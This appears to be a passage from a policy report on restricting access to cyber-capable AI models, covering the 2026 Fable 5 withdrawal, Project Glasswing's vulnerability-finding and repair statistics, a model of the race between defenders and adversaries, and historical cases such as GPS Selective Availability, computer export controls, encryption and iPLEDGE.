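Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the flaw gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could test it because most of those models remained available. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

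The government may also have wanted the withdrawal to give defenders time. Transformer cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. If so, it matters less whether the reported flaw was serious.

Mythos 5 came back first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let Anthropic restore it to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

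Whether that was a good trade depends on how dangerous the technique was, and there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such flaws by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since ordinary models could do the same. Developers and governments could use a scale like this to agree on a rule for stopping before the next release.

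The withdrawal shows that a government and a developer can take a hosted model away from everyone within hours. It shows less about the effects of withdrawing a model that people depend on, because the public had had Fable 5 for only three days and most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online. The same order a year later could have done far more damage, because hospitals or banks might by then have built their systems around the model.

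There is no good count of where the users went. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Others looked at GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released within days of the withdrawal. The AI Daily Brief reported that GLM-5.2 was getting more serious attention than any other Chinese open model.

Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by over 30% in a day. The company used the moment to advertise that its models can't suddenly become unavailable. But the share price reflects what investors expected, not how many people switched. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but the weekly ranking Gordon cites mostly covers days before the suspension.

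Some of the effect may have outlasted the suspension. On 12 July the programmer Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable 5. By then the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic's subscriptions would keep including the model, so the government's order was at most part of the reason.

When a model is withdrawn, the model its users move to affects whether they can be made to turn back again. OpenAI can still withdraw GPT-5.5 from a developer who moves to it, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 from a developer who has downloaded it. If withdrawals become frequent, more people will have a reason to download their models, and the next withdrawal will affect fewer users.

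## Who is delayed, and whether the time is used

A developer can learn a good deal from a small group of users within days. Preparing for attacks takes longer, because somebody has to find the flaws, write fixes and install them on people's computers before attackers have a comparable tool. Restricting access also delays legitimate users. A hospital outside the selected group has to wait for a substitute, and it may wait longer than a criminal gang willing to buy a stolen account.

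### Who finds a substitute first

Commey models the wait as a race between sophisticated adversaries and the defenders whom the developer did not select. Each group gets a substitute at a random time, at a constant yearly rate of λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for excluded defenders, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and excluded defenders about 17.

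Adversaries don't win every race. With these rates they get a substitute first 58% of the time (0.95/1.65). To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each one has the capability and gives later years less weight, at a discount rate ρ. A group that gets a substitute at time T has it for e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

A_i = λ_i / (ρ(λ_i + ρ)).

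This quantity always rises with λ_i, so a restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and excluded defenders have it for 1.90. Each group would have it for 2.86 discounted years if the developer released the model immediately.

In the baseline, excluded defenders have a 50% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, compared with 39% for adversaries. This seems to favor release, because release most helps the people who would otherwise wait longest, but Commey gives several reasons why it could be the worse choice.

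Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get the capability other than public release. A teenager who would never find a reseller can download a published model, so release may give this group almost everything it lacks. Release also cannot be undone if the model turns out a year later to be more dangerous than expected.

The model may also help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is worth five times as much to adversaries, so release still adds slightly more to their expected capability than to the defenders'.

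The opposite extreme is a state that already has an equally good model. A restriction doesn't delay that state, though it may delay the people defending against it. The restriction can still be worthwhile if it keeps enough petty criminals from using the restricted model.

### The chance that selected defenders finish in time

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later, at time τ. This creates a head start only if protection comes first, which Commey writes as T_P < min{T_S, τ}.

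Suppose the defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, so that they need 1/μ years on average. The chance that they finish in a tiny interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Commey treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is their product. Adding it up over every moment before τ gives

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λ_S t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ)).

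The first factor is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if there were never a public release. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time of the public release.

Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5 per year, which means an average wait of just under five months. For adversaries, one could use 5.5 months, the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for hacking ability. That makes λ_S equal to 12/5.5, or about 2.18 per year.

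| Length of the window | Chance of success at μ = 2.5 | Chance if defenders work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 31% |
| 3 months | 37% | 58% |
| 6 months | 48% | 68% |
| 12 months | 53% | 70% |

At the slower speed, no window gives the defenders more than a 53% chance, because adversaries will often have found a substitute before the defenders finish. Extending the window from six months to twelve raises the defenders' chance by about five percentage points, while keeping it at six months and doubling their speed raises it by about twenty.

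The lag between release dates only approximates how long adversaries wait. They may get the model sooner through a leak, or later if they can't run the open-weight version. The constant-rate assumption also matters, since it makes a substitute as likely to appear in the first week as in the twentieth. If a substitute always took exactly 5.5 months, the six-month window would succeed 68% of the time, even at the slower speed. The formula is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting outcomes.

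It also leaves out failed repairs and leaks from the selected group. It ignores any defenders outside the group who find their own substitute before public release, and this omission makes the window look less useful than it is.

### Which policy wins depends on the assumptions

Commey also compared four policies with a score that adds up their benefits and subtracts harm, delay and irreversible losses. In the baseline case, the best policy was to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then release the weights with default safeguards. It narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against taking 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because the program capped the head start at two years.

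Commey then ran 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of substitution and the amount of opportunistic misuse. A second set of 2,048 used wider ranges for the same inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations it won | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Release weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start, then release with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | 32.3% |
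| Release weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations. Because the shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, and nobody has measured most of the inputs, they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

How often controlled access won depended on the assumptions. It won 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It won 25.3% where adversaries found substitutes slowly and 12.9% where they found them quickly. The assumed benefits of release mattered at least as much as the speed of substitution. As those benefits grew, controlled access's share of wins fell from 31.5% to 6.5%, so two people could agree on how fast rivals catch up and still disagree about whether to release a model.

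### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, provides some evidence about μ. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

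Some partners also quickly fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many depend on volunteers, called maintainers, to check reports and write fixes. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious.

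By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Anthropic said the number was low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before Anthropic publishes a flaw, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks. That is probably too low for the whole backlog, because the project was only about six weeks old and an average of completed repairs would leave out the slowest ones.

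The later figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard and two reviews by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The first review is Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws in open-source software | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed flaws confirmed as real | 90.6% (those rated serious) | 91.4% | 94.2% |
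| Repairs on the dashboard | 75 (serious only) | 421 | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | Not comparable | 202 | 217 |

The ledger is a public list with one entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard shows 629 fixed out of 5,087 reported, or 12%.

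Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. The dashboard's figure of 629 is therefore probably the better estimate of repairs. The two counts also differ in trend, since repairs rose by 208 between September and November on the dashboard but by only 15 in the ledger.

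Both percentages may make maintainers look slower than they are. The ledger listed about 2,300 fixed or reported flaws in early September and about 5,100 in November, so many reports were probably less than two months old. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, and some of those may not describe real flaws.

Anthropic's main explanation is a shortage of people to check the findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000. The new service scans a project's code at its maintainers' request and sends them the findings directly. Maintainers no longer have to wait for Anthropic's review, but they have to check the findings themselves.

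### What the critics say

VulnCheck's second review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), argues that the results don't match the alarm Anthropic raised when it launched the project. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. It knew of attackers using only two of the 442.

The second figure alone doesn't show why attackers ignored these flaws. The flaws may not have been very useful, or maintainers may have repaired them in time.

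VulnCheck has better evidence that Claude exaggerates the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

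These rejections don't directly contradict the 94.2% confirmation rate. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Maintainers can therefore waste a good deal of work even when the confirmation rate is high.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made a broader criticism in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic withheld the details, and he denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

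Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. It partly addresses the complaint by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can later check whether it changed the details. But until then they have to take most of the findings on trust.

Schneier's claim about other models is harder to settle. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the security company Intel 471, Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times under similar conditions. That is a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, but the figures don't cover competitors' models.

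The open-source figures also leave out most of what partners did with their own software. Microsoft, a launch partner, fixed roughly 972 flaws in its September update, a record (Schneier 2026). In June, well-known organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI 2026). Some of the increase must come from other models and from people looking harder, so Glasswing doesn't account for all of it.

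### Was the head start long enough?

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat its release as the arrival of the comparable models that Glasswing was meant to prepare for. They work for Anthropic, which benefits if people see an unrestricted rival as dangerous. If they are right, the head start lasted about as long as the measured lags suggested.

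For a company like Mozilla, which owns its code and can send updates straight to users, a few months was enough to repair hundreds of flaws. So the premise that the time gained is too short to prepare is false for such companies, at least for the flaws they found first.

It fits open-source software much better. If the average report was two to three months old in November, a 12% repair rate implies a μ of about 0.5 to 0.8 a year, far below Commey's 2.5. With those values, a six-month window has a 14% to 21% chance of success rather than 48%. This estimate is rough because the average age is a guess and some reports were wrong. But even doubling μ would leave volunteers well short of the baseline.

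Repairs go faster when people work on their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had repaired over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of its Claude Security tool. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Selecting more defenders or giving them a better model may therefore help less than paying maintainers to check and repair the flaws that ordinary models already find.

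### From a published repair to an updated computer

A finished patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Publishing its code before they get the update can even help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

In those tests, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out. The model needed under two days for each attack. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about as much on them.

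The $1,000 cost of each successful attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. A real attacker would have had to do similar groundwork, but only once.

Publishing a repair can itself help attackers, so defenders have finished only when users have the update, and T_P has to be that moment. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly now, which may still be too slow. The study makes no claim about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall.

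A related problem is that different models increasingly find the same software flaws, so Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for three months. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore gives maintainers less time. Starting in January 2027, the period before the company publishes a flaw will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

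Commey's formula shows the risk of publishing sooner. Here T_S is the time when an attacker finds the flaw independently, and τ is the time when Anthropic publishes it. At the rates used above, cutting the period before publication from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of a timely repair from 37% to 17%. Maintainers would have to work about two and a half times as fast to make up the difference. They may work that fast under a tighter deadline, and Anthropic plans to send a proposed repair with each report where it can. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

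### How user-led diffusion affects the race

User-led diffusion can help defenders whom no AI developer selected. A volunteer who maintains a small program can check it with a public model right away, without asking Anthropic or an employer. In Commey's terms, this raises λ_D. Because maintainers know their own code, its users and its history, it also extends protection to programs that a group of 50 large organisations would never check.

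Defenders outside Glasswing were already using AI to find flaws before Glasswing began. According to Intel 471, the security company Aisle reported that its system had found all 12 previously unknown flaws repaired in the encryption software OpenSSL in January 2026. In Commey's simulations, immediate release with safeguards did best in 26.8% of combinations where extra defenders added little and in 60.4% where they added a lot.

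But people who adopt AI on their own can also send maintainers more reports than they can check. A maintainer who can check ten reports a week keeps up when nine arrive, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 52 after half a year. A new report then waits more than five weeks. Making flaws easier to find can therefore delay repairs to the worst ones, unless somebody sorts the reports first.

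The maintainers of curl have already changed their rules for this reason. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October they have accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves them work, but attackers learn of those flaws at the same time as the maintainers.

User-led diffusion does even less to speed up the last step, installing repairs. A nurse can start using a chatbot over lunch but can't update the hospital's scanners. The hospital has to test the update, check that its other systems still work and find an hour when no patient needs the machine. Staff can avoid procurement rules when they open a chatbot, but those rules still govern most of the equipment that attackers would target. So individuals may speed up the search for flaws, among both attackers and defenders, while institutions keep installing repairs at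 their old pace.

Home users are better off here, since browsers and phones usually update automatically. Attackers who can't reach these users may turn to organisations that update slowly.

### Proposals for differential access

"Differential access" means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The term comes from *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report proposes promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying access by default to the riskiest. Even in the strictest case, some defenders should get access early enough to prepare.

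Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers are versions of this. The people who coined the term argue in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection at the organisations that need it most.

A water company with one IT technician could pass an identity check, but the technician may not have time to run the model, let alone act on 300 findings. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Glasswing's 12 launch partners were large technology firms, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators were apparently less involved. Those firms' software runs almost everywhere, so repairing it protects many other people, but it does not protect the water company's own specialised equipment.

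IAPS therefore wants the government to help with deployment, which a developer's usage grants can't achieve alone. An article in War on the Rocks instead proposes verified and logged access for federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with fast admission during a major incident. That would help defenders whose requests are blocked by filters during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face, but it would not give the water company another technician.

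Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that gating can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Aisle builds AI security tools and would benefit from easier access to models, but Commey's comparison of λ_S and λ_D shows how she could be right. Unlike a small charity, a large bank can get into a selected group or build its own tools.

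The American government has started to work on repairs as well as access. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check AI-assisted findings, rank them and send them to the defenders who need them. This could shorten maintainers' queues if it removes false and duplicate reports. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how much faster repairs had become.

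Commey proposes tying a head start to milestones rather than a date. The developer would record how many repairs defenders have tested, which open-source components those repairs cover and who helps organisations that can't install them alone. It would also review the restriction whenever a new foreign model appears or the promised repairs don't arrive.

Anthropic's timing in 2026 came fairly close to the second part. Eight days after its researchers wrote that comparable models had arrived, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company had merged Glasswing into its three tiers of verified access. By then a narrow restriction no longer kept the capability from attackers who could use GLM-5.3, so there was much less reason to exclude honest defenders.

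## Earlier technologies that users adopted first, and which controls held

Other gatekeepers have had to loosen a restriction once people could get what they wanted elsewhere. Some lost control almost completely, while others kept part of it for decades. Five earlier technologies help explain the difference.

### Personal computers and smartphones at work

Around 1980, a manager who wanted a sales forecast usually had to ask the company's computing department, which ran the mainframe and often had a long queue. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979 for about $100. It ran on an Apple II, which cost two or three thousand dollars, so a department could often buy both from its own budget. The computing department's say over computer purchases had limited who could use computers, but this control worked only while computers were expensive.

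That gate lasted a few years. Computing departments then regained some control by offering help. By the mid-1980s many large companies had "information centres", which trained staff and supported a short list of machines and programs. Someone who bought an unlisted machine might get no training and no connection to the company's data. Gerrity and Rockart (1986), in *End-User Computing: Are You a Leader or a Laggard?*, recommended a "managed free economy", in which staff choose their own tools and the centre sets standards and provides support.

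This gave companies influence over which machines people bought, but not over whether the spreadsheets people made were correct. Ray Panko reviewed audits of spreadsheets in everyday use and found that most of the spreadsheets contained errors.

Smartphones followed a similar course. Before 2007, many companies issued BlackBerry phones, which their IT staff could lock or erase remotely. The first iPhone had no comparable controls, but employees bought it and wanted their work email on it. Apple added remote erasing and a connection to Microsoft's corporate mail system in 2008, and broader management tools in 2010.

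An employer could then let staff use their own phones for work email if they accepted a passcode and remote erasing. The control now applied when a phone was connected to the employer's systems, rather than when it was bought. It held because employees wanted access to work email, which only the employer could give them. An employer still cannot control a phone that never connects to its systems, which is also why workplace bans on chatbots are hard to enforce.

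### GPS and the degraded signal

GPS receivers work out where they are from timing signals that American military satellites broadcast. In March 1990 the Defense Department turned on Selective Availability, which varied the satellites' clocks slightly so that civilian receivers were accurate only to within 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) puts military accuracy at about 21 metres. Both figures applied 95% of the time.

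Surveyors were among the first civilian users of GPS, but soldiers also turned to civilian equipment. The U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War* notes that the Army owned only 500 demonstration receivers when it began deploying to the Gulf in 1990. According to GPS World's *Lost in the Desert They Demanded GPS*, troops asked their parents for receivers. The National Research Council reports that the Defense Department bought more than 10,000 commercial receivers during the war. These couldn't remove the error that Selective Availability added to civilian signals. Because its troops depended on these receivers, the military switched Selective Availability off while the war lasted.

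In peacetime, companies removed the error with a technique called differential GPS. Suppose a radio station stands at a point that surveyors have measured exactly, but its GPS receiver places it 60 metres too far east. Receivers on nearby ships use the same satellites and have almost the same error. The station broadcasts a correction, and the ships apply it. (Real systems correct the distance to each satellite separately.)

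Selective Availability, the error the US military deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, gave people a reason to pay for corrections. Soon the Coast Guard was also spending government money to remove that error, by broadcasting free corrections for American harbours.

The Defense Department argued that differential GPS corrections took effort and skill to use, and that it could jam or destroy local stations in a war. The National Research Council committee replied that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could operate differential GPS as well. Russia's system, GLONASS, also broadcast a signal without deliberate errors. The committee predicted that relying on Selective Availability "will ultimately fail" and recommended jamming signals in the war zone instead.

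President Clinton ended Selective Availability on the night of 1 May 2000, ten years after it began. A 1996 presidential policy, reproduced by SpaceNews, had announced the intention to end it within a decade. The reason for the exact timing is less clear. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) lists several theories, including that the government wanted to discourage Europe from building its own satellite system, that it wanted to help Al Gore's presidential campaign, and that the military had found it no longer needed the feature.

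Civilian users benefited at once. *Data From the First Week*, a government comparison at one station, found 95% of positions within 45 metres of the true point on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. This reduced the area a rescuer would need to search for a lost walker by a factor of about 50.

The military kept its encrypted signal, and *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) reports that it was developing ways to deny GPS to adversaries in particular regions. The government had replaced a permanent restriction on everyone with a temporary one on people near a conflict. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without Selective Availability, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

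### Export limits on fast computers

The US and its allies began coordinating controls on exports to communist countries in 1949, and for decades these covered nearly all computers. But by the 1980s, factories around the world were making millions of small computers for offices and homes. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department gave up trying to control machines like the IBM PC-XT. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made.

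Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a test for where to set the limit. They measured a computer's speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer whose export nobody can control any longer, F the speed of the fastest one that countries of concern already have from other sources, and R the speed that a feared use requires. A licensing threshold T works only if

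max{U, F} < T < R.

If the speed threshold for export licences is too low, buyers can get an equally fast machine without a licence. If it is too high, a company can freely export a machine that is fast enough for the feared use. No threshold will work if that use needs less speed than buyers can already get without a licence.

Deciding what counts as uncontrollable takes judgement. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen room-sized supercomputers, but not of thousands of smaller machines sold through dealers. Tracking is harder still if owners can add processors without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer model of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when a second-hand market had developed.

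They estimated U at about 4,200 Mtops in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and thought it was higher than F throughout. One group of military uses, including acoustic sensor development, began at around 7,000 Mtops, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000. The table applies their test to the thresholds the government chose for sales to countries such as Russia and China.

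| Date | Threshold in Mtops | Uncontrollable level | Does the threshold pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,500 | 4,200 | No, it is too low |
| 1996, military buyers | 2,000 | 4,800 | No, it is too low |
| 1996, civilian buyers | 7,000 | 4,800 | Yes, for uses that need more than 7,000 |
| 1997, civilian buyers | 7,000 | 7,600 | No, it is now too low |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Up to 70,000, if clusters count | No, for work that clusters can do |

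The civilian threshold held for about a year. By 1997 the government could no longer control computers of up to 7,600 Mtops, so no threshold could protect the uses that began at 7,000. A threshold between 7,600 and 10,000 could still have protected the uses that began at 10,000. Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would leave those uses unprotected too.

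The gap between U and R was closing from both sides. Ordinary buyers of workstations and PCs paid for faster chips, and manufacturers then combined many of these chips into one powerful machine, which raised U. Better software let engineers do the same calculation on a slower computer, which lowered R. User-led diffusion therefore helped defeat the control, even though ordinary users never wanted a supercomputer.

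*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study said manufacturers lose track of their machines once there are anywhere from 200 to several thousand of them. GAO also found that countries such as China could not easily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from suppliers outside the US without restrictions. Stricter controls might therefore have held for longer if the government had been willing to pay for more inspections and accept lost sales.

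Two years later GAO itself called the controls ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that such clusters had reached about 70,000 Mtops. That figure overstates what buyers gained, because some calculations run badly on clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, had concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

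McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the export control threshold rose from 195 Mtops in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling about once a year. New desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops by 2004, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. The government still required licences for the fastest machines and banned almost all sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

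Exporters also broke the rules, and GAO reports that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But the authorities could sometimes recover illegally exported computers, because they are physical objects. A Chinese military research institute had bought a Sun Microsystems machine without a licence, and the machine was returned to the United States in 1997.

### Encryption

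Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was much harder to recover. In 1991, the US classed strong versions as munitions that nobody could export without a licence. That June, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

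People also found a legal way round the rules. Printed books didn't need an export licence, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies had meanwhile written their own encryption software, and in 1999 Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

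The rules did affect what most people used. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

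People outside the US who used the export version of a web browser therefore had weak encryption, though enthusiasts could get strong encryption by downloading PGP. Few did, partly because PGP was so hard to use. In a 1999 study by Whitten and Tygar, only four of 12 people managed to send a signed and encrypted email with it within 90 minutes. The export control probably delayed everyday encryption for years, but it did little to stop criminals or foreign governments with technical skill.

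In January 2000, almost nine years after PGP came out, the US government began letting companies export strong retail encryption to most countries with a single review. Foreign competition, free-speech lawsuits and the growth of online shopping had made the old rules hard to defend. The government kept the review requirement and its embargoes on a few countries.

The old rules also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that tricked browsers and websites into using the weak keys that the rules had once required in export versions. The attack worked because many programs still supported those keys 15 years after anyone had needed them.

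### Isotretinoin and iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. It has required a prescription in the United States since its approval there in 1982, so patients didn't get it before it was controlled. It is a useful comparison because the requirement has lasted even though many people want the drug.

The current American programme, iPLEDGE, began in 2006. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers for a stricter programme because an earlier one, SMART, had limited success. The four companies that made the drug set up one shared register, which wholesalers, pharmacies, prescribers and patients all have to join.

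Under the original rules, a woman who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before her first prescription. She also had to commit to two forms of contraception, or to abstinence, starting a month before treatment. Every month she took another test, her doctor entered the result and counselled her again, and she confirmed her contraception. Only then could the pharmacy give her the next month's pills.

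The register has controlled legal supply for 20 years, although some people bypass it by buying the drug online. It has been much less effective at preventing pregnancies. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies among patients between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%.

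Researchers disagree about whether iPLEDGE did better than SMART. The same article concludes that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure to the drug. But *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* cites a comparison at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in California as showing a significant fall.

That comparison covered 9,912 courses of treatment but only 29 exposures, too few to detect a modest improvement. If half the courses had been under each programme, iPLEDGE would have had to cut exposures by about 60%, from about 21 to 8, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

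International comparisons are also inconclusive. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* reports 3.5 to 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany, 3.3 to 6.5 in the US and 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes Canada's programme as voluntary, so the strict American register, iPLEDGE, doesn't seem to have produced a much lower rate. But the American figure includes the years before iPLEDGE and relies on reports to the FDA, which miss some pregnancies. In France, the rate was below 1 per 1,000.

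A rate per user can also understate the benefit. Prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began. If 20% fewer women took the drug and the rate per user stayed the same, there would be 20% fewer exposed pregnancies. But some of the women who didn't take the drug would have gone without a treatment they needed.

Patients and doctors also face other burdens. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* describes iPLEDGE as one of the strictest such programmes, requiring more administrative work than others. In December 2021, a change of computer system locked out many patients and pharmacists and interrupted treatment. In 2023, the FDA told manufacturers to relax several rules, including a 19-day wait for some patients who had not collected their first prescription in time.

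iPLEDGE can therefore keep control of the drug and still fail to prevent much of the harm. It can make a pharmacy wait for a negative test, but it can't make a patient use contraception at home.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five cases by features that could affect whether a control holds.

| Case | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Substitutes | Whether the gatekeeper can see use | What the gate offers users |
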